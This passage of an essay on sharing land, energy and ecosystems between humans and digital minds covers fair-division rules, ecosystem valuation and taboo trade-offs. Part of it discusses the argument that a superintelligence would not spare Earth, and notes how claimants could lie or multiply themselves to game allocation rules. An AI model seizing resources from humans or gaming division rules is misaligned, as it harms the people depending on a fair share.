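All the proofs assume that each claimant needs goods in fixed proportions, so that extra land is useless without extra power. Dolev, Feitelson and colleagues (2011), in *No Justified Complaints*, make the same assumption for a rival rule and call it limiting. A program short of bandwidth, for example, can compress its data, which uses more processor time. *Capturing Resource Tradeoffs in Fair* notes that programmers can often write the same task in several ways, some using more processor time and others more memory.

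Land and power are even easier to exchange. The first division leaves 4 hectares idle, and solar panels on them would produce 200 to 400 kilowatts, enough for another 20 to 40 digital minds. So the rule wastes land here, and its proof of efficiency doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the supply of each good is fixed. If the treaty allowed the panels, it would also have to specify whose land they stood on and who got the electricity.

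The proof about lying depends on further assumptions. Parkes and colleagues at first assume that users can run fractions of a task. They show that if users can only run whole tasks, no rule can prevent users from gaining by lying while also wasting nothing and guaranteeing everyone at least an equal split. Metin found that users can then gain by inflating their requests under Dominant Resource Fairness. Suppose two users share four processors and run tasks that need one each. If both make honest requests, they get two each. If one user asks for processors in blocks of three, and the scheduler breaks ties by serving the larger request first, that user gets three and the other gets one.

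*Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) examines needs that change over time. If the operator equalises the total each user has received, a user can sometimes gain by asking for nothing now and collecting more later. A digital mind that can pause without discomfort could do this easily, but a person could not pretend for long not to need food.

### Is it fair, or only a convention?

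One argument for equal dominant shares is that, as Parkes and colleagues observe, the rule is Pazner and Schmeidler's egalitarian equivalence with the whole supply as the reference bundle. Each side in the settlement would be as well off with 80 per cent of everything as with what it has, so neither has the better bundle, judged by each side's own preferences.

But the choice of reference still determines the shares, as it did in the last section. The settlement has 20 hectares and 1,000 kilowatts, so treating 80 per cent of the land as equal to 80 per cent of the power makes a hectare worth 50 kilowatts. After the land doubles, a hectare is worth 25. The rule therefore does contain an exchange rate, which is set by the totals rather than by negotiation, and whoever decides what goes into the totals can change it.

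Dolev and colleagues' rule starts from equally reasonable principles but gives a different answer. Each user is entitled to an agreed percentage, which matters only for *bottlenecks*, the resources that have run out. Users have no justified complaint if they get all they ask for or at least their agreed percentage of some bottleneck. Suppose humans and digital minds are each entitled to half. Humans want enough for 100 people, the most that the land can feed, which takes only a quarter of the power. Since that is less than their half, they get all they ask for, and the remaining 750 kilowatts run 75 digital minds. The digital minds would gain nothing by registering as two or three claimants, each with the same entitlement as the humans, because the humans would still be entitled to at least a quarter of the power.

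This seems fairer to the humans. Under Dominant Resource Fairness, they have to stop at 80 people because they hold so much land, even though no digital mind wants it. But under this rule a claimant can sometimes gain by misstating what it needs. The rule also takes the entitlements as given. Dolev and colleagues call their source "immaterial", which is fine for customers who have paid for part of a cluster, but humans and digital minds would be arguing about where their entitlements come from.

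A total utilitarian would reject both rules. Parkes and colleagues consider a pool of several resources. Each resource has one specialist who wants only that resource, and a large crowd of other users needs all of them. If each user's welfare is the share of its dominant resource that it can use, total welfare is highest when the specialists get everything, but Dominant Resource Fairness gives nearly everything to the crowd. With ten resources, it can produce as little as about a tenth of the maximum total welfare. They prove that the same flaw affects any rule that prevents envy, prevents users from gaining by lying, or guarantees each user at least an equal split.

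People's judgments of such cases depend on more than the quantities. In an experiment published in 1984, Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to divide grapefruit and avocados between two men, one of whom could get a needed vitamin only from grapefruit. About four fifths chose the division that gave both men the same amount of the vitamin. When the same numbers described how much each man liked the fruit, fewer than a third did so. A scheduler receives only a list of requests, so it would treat both cases alike.

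The rule also guarantees no minimum. Suppose the settlement has 80 humans and 800 digital minds, each a separate claimant. Everyone's dominant share is then 1/820, which provides about 12 per cent of what each needs. The digital minds can run for 2.9 hours a day, but the humans starve. If the settlement first set aside 16 hectares and 200 kilowatts for the humans, each digital mind could still run for 2.4 hours a day.

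## Pricing the living Earth, and the refusal to price it

A settlement that sets land aside for its people before dividing the rest could also set aside a forest. Or it could put a price on the forest and let it compete for land with wheat and solar panels. Ecologists and economists have tried to estimate such a price for the whole planet, and many people think they shouldn't have.

### The $33 trillion estimate

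In 1997 the ecologist Robert Costanza and twelve colleagues published an estimate in *Nature* of how much the world's ecosystems are worth to people each year. They valued 17 *ecosystem services*, such as flood protection, pollination and the supply of fish, at a total of $16 trillion to $54 trillion, with an average of $33 trillion. Most of these services are not bought or sold.

Costanza's group divided the Earth's surface into 16 types, such as open ocean and tropical forest, and collected studies that had valued a hectare of each type somewhere. For each type, they multiplied the average value by the number of hectares worldwide. At a later estimate of $12,512 a hectare per year, for example, the world's 200 million hectares of lakes and rivers are worth $2.5 trillion a year.

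*Valuing Ecosystem Services* (Heal, 2000) explains how economists estimate such values. They can value fertile soil by comparing the prices of farms with different soil, or a park by adding up what visitors spend to get there. If nobody spends anything, they can ask people what they would pay. They can also estimate what a replacement would cost. New York City could have built a water filtration plant for $6 billion to $8 billion, plus running costs, but it restored the Catskills watershed for $1 billion to $2 billion instead. Heal denies that the plant's cost makes the watershed worth $9 billion, because the city never paid that. Replacement cost is a fair guide to value only if somebody would buy the replacement.

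The 1997 paper compared its total with a world output of $18 trillion. In *The value of ecosystem services* (1998), Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues admitted that they had mistakenly used the 1987 figure, and that the right one was about $25 trillion.

They revised the estimate in Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services*. The new total was $125 trillion a year, against $46 trillion for the old one in the same 2007 dollars:

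| Type of surface | Area, 1997 and 2011 (million hectares) | Value per hectare, old and new | Total, old and new (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 33,200 / 33,200 | $348 / $660 | $11.6 / $21.9 |
| Coral reefs | 62 / 28 | $8,384 / $352,249 | $0.5 / $9.9 |
| Tidal marsh and mangroves | 165 / 128 | $13,786 / $193,843 | $2.3 / $24.8 |
| Tropical forest | 1,900 / 1,258 | $2,769 / $5,382 | $5.3 / $6.8 |
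| Grassland | 3,898 / 4,418 | $321 / $4,166 | $1.2 / $18.4 |

Costanza and colleagues attribute most of the increase to more complete studies, such as new work on how mangroves protect coasts from storms. But a few very high values raise the averages considerably. The 139 estimates for coastal wetlands range from $300 to $887,828 a hectare, and their median is $12,163, a sixteenth of the mean. Using the median for tidal marsh and mangroves would cut the total by about $23 trillion, or nearly a fifth.

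The 2014 paper also estimates that changes in land use between 1997 and 2011 cost the world $4.3 trillion to $20.2 trillion a year in lost services. This estimate looks unreliable. More than half of the upper figure comes from a recorded fall in the area of coral reefs, which better maps could produce even if no coral had died. The implied loss of tropical forest is 46 million hectares a year, several times the rate of deforestation that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found in its surveys.

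### "A serious underestimate of infinity"

Heal's main warning is that a price shows what a little more or less of something is worth, given how much there already is, and cannot be used to work out the cost of losing the whole supply. Water was free in nineteenth-century Britain because there was more of it than anyone wanted, while diamonds were expensive because they were rare.

Costanza's group scaled values of this kind up to the entire planet. The economist Michael Toman called the result "a serious underestimate of infinity", because without any ecosystems there would be no people.

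The method can also overestimate value. *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services*, by the economist R. David Simpson in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of a 40-foot strip of trees beside a stream that removes three quarters of the pollution flowing towards it. Each further 40 feet removes three quarters of what is left. After 200 feet, less than 0.1 per cent of the pollution remains, so the next strip is worth less than a thousandth as much as the first. Researchers who apply the first strip's value to every similar forest will get far too high a total. So although $33 trillion is too low as the cost of losing everything, it may well be too high as the sum of what each hectare adds.

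Defenders of the figure reply that national accounts use the same method. Statisticians value farming by multiplying prices by quantities, and nobody objects that the answer should be infinite because the economy would collapse without food. This is a good defence of using the figure to measure relative size, as Costanza and colleagues intend. But the figure is a poor basis for deciding whether to give up a tenth of the biosphere, because prices would change a great deal as the biosphere shrank.

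Another objection is that people can't pay more than they earn, so nature's services can't be worth more than the world's income. The 2014 total is larger than world output, which was about $75 trillion in 2011. Costanza and colleagues respond by imagining two planets that are identical except that people pay the full price for every ecosystem service on one and nothing on the other. On the second planet, which resembles Earth, measured output leaves out most of what nature provides, so nature's contribution can easily be larger than that output.

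This seems right as accounting, since a parent's unpaid childcare can be worth more than the parent's wages. But it would not help humans if they had to outbid digital minds to keep the biosphere, because they could bid only the money they had. Heal notes that food shortages in poor countries don't push up world food prices, because the people there can't afford to compete.

The best argument for pricing nature is that people who refuse to may end up treating it as free. A government that lets a developer drain a wetland has implicitly decided that the wetland is worth less than whatever replaces it, and Costanza and colleagues would rather make that judgement openly. The philosopher Mark Sagoff answers that markets already price nature's services, often at zero because they are so plentiful. He thinks moral, aesthetic, cultural and spiritual reasons are reason enough to protect nature.

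Heal argues that saving ecosystems depends on whether their owners earn more by conserving them, and that valuing ecosystems is neither necessary nor sufficient. He thought that payments for storing carbon could reach $100 to $150 a hectare each year, considerably more than cleared rainforest land could earn. Those payments would be less than 3 per cent of the 2014 value of a hectare of tropical forest, so saving a forest may cost far less than the forest is worth, at least until a richer buyer wants the land.

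Costanza and colleagues also call the choice of unit "arbitrary" at some level. They once valued the world's ecosystems with a model of energy flows and converted the result into money. This gave $34 trillion, almost the same as their separate money estimate, but the agreement looks less impressive now that the money estimate has nearly tripled.

### Anger at the question

When researchers ask people what a forest is worth to them, some object to pricing it and either refuse to answer or name an impossible sum. Researchers usually drop these replies, so the results cover only people who accept the question.

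The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied this kind of refusal in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). In one experiment, participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or use the money for other things, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. Tetlock calls this a *taboo trade-off*, because it sets something sacred against money. In the other version, Robert had one liver for two dying boys, which is a *tragic trade-off* between two sacred things. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he found the decision quick and easy or slow and difficult.

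Participants thought worse of Robert for taking longer to choose between a child and money, even if he saved Johnny, but better of him for taking longer to choose between two children. Reading about a taboo trade-off also made participants more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, which the researchers interpreted as an attempt to cleanse themselves morally.

Later researchers have mostly tested the idea in new settings rather than repeating the same procedure. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Some deals required the participants' side to give up something such as land, and others added a material benefit in return. Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, the benefit made the deal more offensive and increased support for violence against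 it. A deal in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred caused less anger. By the same logic, people who regard a rainforest as sacred might be more insulted by an offer of extra kilowatts than by a plain request to give it up.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that people who said they would never trade away a sacred value often did when the harm to it was small or unlikely. Outrage at a trade doesn't prove that the trade is wrong. Hospitals have to choose between transplants and equipment, and an administrator who refuses to think about the choice will choose badly. Negotiators should still expect that offering such a trade will do some damage.

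### Goods that no scale can rank

Philosophers have given a different reason for refusing, which doesn't depend on how anyone feels. They argue that some goods are *incommensurable*, meaning that no single scale measures the value of both. Joseph Raz defended this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The usual argument for it, the small-improvement argument, can be applied to a choice between a wood and a data centre that would house a thousand digital minds:

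1. After careful thought, officials judge that a wood of 900 hectares is neither better nor worse than the data centre.
2. A similar wood of 1,000 hectares is better than the smaller one.
3. The officials judge that the larger wood isn't better than the data centre either, because an extra 100 hectares doesn't settle such a difficult choice.
4. If the smaller wood and the data centre were exactly equal in value, anything better than the smaller wood would also be better than the data centre. Step 3 rules this out.

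So the smaller wood is neither better nor worse than the data centre, nor equal to it. Any two numbers on a scale stand in one of these three relations, so the values of the wood and the data centre can't both be numbers on the same scale.

Step 3 is the weak point, because the officials may not know which option is better. Someone who lifts two heavy boxes may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after adding a coin to one, yet each box has an exact weight. Defenders of the argument reply that a person can know everything relevant about two careers, say as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and still find that a slightly higher salary doesn't decide between them. The philosopher John Broome has suggested that "better than" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is vague for a man who has lost some of his hair.

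Ruth Chang thinks that goods without a common unit can still be compared. Mozart is a better artist than a hopeless sculptor. In a series of sculptors running from that one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last, it would be odd if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being *on a par*.

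Unless the officials are just ignorant, these views leave a range of defensible prices for the wood. Outside that range, the answer may be obvious, since few people would save one ordinary tree instead of vaccinating a thousand children. Inside it, no further fact settles the price, so whoever sets it is making a decision and can't present it as a measurement.

People choose between such goods all the time, but their choices reveal less about value than Costanza and colleagues suggest when they claim that every decision involving a trade-off already contains a valuation. Somebody who becomes a lawyer instead of a clarinettist has picked one of two reasonable options, and might equally have picked the other, without discovering that the law is worth 1.3 times as much as music.

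Treating every such choice as open is dangerous, however. Suppose the officials swap the 1,000-hectare wood for the data centre, which they may do because neither is better. A year later, they accept an offer to swap the data centre for the 900-hectare wood. Each swap was reasonable by itself, but together the two swaps lost 100 hectares. With enough swaps, officials could give away the whole wood without ever making a choice they thought wrong. They can avoid this by remembering their earlier choices and refusing any swap that leaves them with less than they once had.

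### Things with a value but no market

Many people who say that nature has no price mean that nobody should sell it, which is a separate claim from saying that no scale can measure it. Democracies forbid people to sell their votes, even though all the votes in an election count the same and a candidate could work out what one more would be worth. Conversely, someone may think that no scale ranks a Rembrandt against a hospital wing and still let a museum sell the painting to build the wing.

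Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that some things should be kept off the market because people value things in different ways, such as by using, respecting or loving them, and selling a thing treats it as merely something to use. Raz made a related point about marriage. A man might take a job that separates him from his wife for a month because the pay is good, yet be indignant if a stranger offered him the same sum to stay away from her for a month. The time and money are the same in both cases, but only the second offer puts a price on his wife's company.

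Costanza agrees that most ecosystems should not be for sale. Costanza and colleagues argue that markets suit ecosystems badly, because it is hard to stop anyone from enjoying a stable climate, and one person's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. Costanza has written elsewhere that communities should manage ecosystems as common property under a public trust. A price could still help under such a trust, for example in working out what a company owes after an oil spill. Negotiators could therefore accept the $125 trillion figure for calculating compensation without allowing anyone to buy a coral reef.

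### What it costs to spare the Earth

Physical units make the Earth look very small. The Sun's light spreads out over a sphere with a radius *d* of 150 million kilometres, and the Earth, with a radius *R* of 6,371 kilometres, blocks a disc of it. The fraction that the Earth receives is

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The 0.01 per cent of resources that Shulman and Bostrom would leave to humans, if it were a share of the Sun's output, would cover this about 220,000 times over. A civilisation that used all of the Sun's light would lose as much energy by sparing the Earth as it would by switching everything off for a seventieth of a second each year.

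The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that we can't expect digital minds to leave the Earth alone just because it receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. He compares this with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, who then had about $170 billion. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth is $77.18. Arnault would not miss the money, but he won't send it to a stranger just because the stranger asks.

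Yudkowsky also considers whether trade would protect humans. David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain by trading even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the theory doesn't guarantee the weaker party enough to live on, and that it assumes the stronger party can't do better by taking the weaker one's land. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the invention of the tractor, but people sent them to slaughter anyway.

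He also doesn't expect a superintelligence to run out of uses for energy. Some of its goals might be easy to satisfy, such as the goal of Shulman and Bostrom's mind, which wants a red button pressed once. But if it had thousands of goals, just one without an upper limit would give it a use for any remaining energy.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the essay deals only with trade, while many people who expect humans to survive do so for other reasons. One is that an AI might care about humans a little. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had argued earlier that even very slight concern could be enough, because sparing humans would take so few of the AI's resources. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, doubted that the AI's concern would take a form that humans would want. An AI might like having humans around the way people like having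 pugs, which were bred from wolves into a form few wolves would have chosen.

How much a superintelligence would have to care about the Earth to spare it depends on how much energy it controls. Suppose it values energy in direct proportion to the amount and cares about the Earth a trillionth as much as about everything else it could do. If it controls only the Sun, leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 450 times more energy than it is willing to. If it controls the hundred billion or more stars of the Milky Way, the Earth's sunlight is less than one part in 10^20 of its energy, and it would easily spare the Earth. But it would start with only the Earth's resources, and leaving them alone then would mean giving up the largest share of what it controls.

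Yudkowsky seems right that nobody has a reason to give something up just because it is small. But his argument is about what a powerful AI would do, and a fair division also depends on what it ought to do. If there is a moral reason to keep the Earth alive, the small sacrifice matters because it leaves only a weak reason not to.

A total utilitarian might not find that reason weak. Solar panels that turned a fifth of the Earth's sunlight into electricity could run about 3.5 trillion reference digital minds, or more than 400 for every living person. If each of those lives is as good as a human one, they are worth just as much even though the Sun could support billions of times as many.

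### Price, share or exclusion

Negotiators dividing resources between humans and digital minds could price the biosphere, give it a fixed share, or set it aside before dividing the rest.

A price on the biosphere would protect it only until somebody could afford to pay. At 10 watts per square metre, a hectare of solar panels runs ten reference digital minds. If they paid for the services that a hectare of grassland provides, valued at $4,166 a year, each would owe $417. That is about a third of the $1,190 a year that each would pay for capacity in PJM's auction, so any mind that could afford its electricity could probably also afford to cover grassland with panels. Tidal marsh would cost each mind $19,400 a year at the mean value, or $1,200 at the median. Even $19,400 is only about a tenth of what the mind's chips would rent for at 2025 prices. More efficient chips would lower the cost per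 mind, because each hectare would run more minds.

Prices can also hide losses. The ecologist William Rees objects that a country can destroy part of its natural wealth and still appear to have preserved it, because what remains becomes scarcer and so more valuable. In the 2014 figures for coral, the area more than halved while the total value rose about nineteenfold. New studies explain most of that rise, but the change would still have satisfied a treaty that required only that the biosphere keep its value in dollars.

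A *fixed share* of energy or matter avoids dollars but leaves open which energy or matter the biosphere gets. It could not use 1.7 × 10^17 watts, roughly the sunlight the Earth receives, if that energy were delivered near Mercury. Basing the share on the energy that life uses would also fail. Plants and algae turn only about a thousandth of the Earth's sunlight into growth, so a treaty that counted only this energy would allow digital minds to take the other 99.9 per cent, and the oceans would freeze. The biosphere's share would have to be particular places with roughly their present light, water and temperature, which is hardly a share at all.

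The third rule, *exclusion*, sets those places aside first and divides only what remains. In 1991, for example, the countries that jointly govern Antarctica agreed to ban mining there, except for research, without first working out what the minerals were worth. Governments have done something similar on a smaller scale whenever they created a national park.

Even while everyone still lives on Earth, a treaty could put all forests, wetlands, grassland and oceans off limits and still leave room for a large energy supply. The 2014 paper counts 2.2 billion hectares of desert. At 10 watts per square metre, solar panels on all of it would produce about 2.2 × 10^14 watts, which is more than ten times the world's present energy use and enough to run almost 22 billion reference digital minds. Deserts have their own plants and animals, so the treaty's drafters would want to exclude parts of them too.

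The harder question is whose share should shrink to make room for woodland. On the plot of 2,400 square metres described earlier, the human and the digital mind each get 80 per cent of what they need. If they first set aside 600 square metres as woodland, each gets 60 per cent. A digital mind that has no use for birdsong could complain that it had lost a quarter of its power for the human's pleasure. If the woodland came out of the human's share instead, the mind would keep its 8 kilowatts and the human would get half the food they need. The first arrangement is fair if the woodland matters for its own sake or for the animals in it, and the second is fair if it is only there for the human to enjoy.

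Humans might end up on the excluded list themselves, like the white rhinos to which Shulman and Bostrom compare them. A reserve might feed them more reliably than a percentage of resources would, but like the rhinos, they might have no say in its boundaries.

Exclusion can also be abused. If humans can remove something from the pool because it is sacred to them, digital minds can reasonably ask for the same right, perhaps for the machines that ran the first of them. Their makers could then design a million minds that held the Sahara sacred, and claim all of it. A treaty could guard against this by excluding only things that existed, and that somebody valued for their own sake, before anyone proposed the treaty. This rule would exclude the rainforests and coral reefs but leave most of the desert to be divided.
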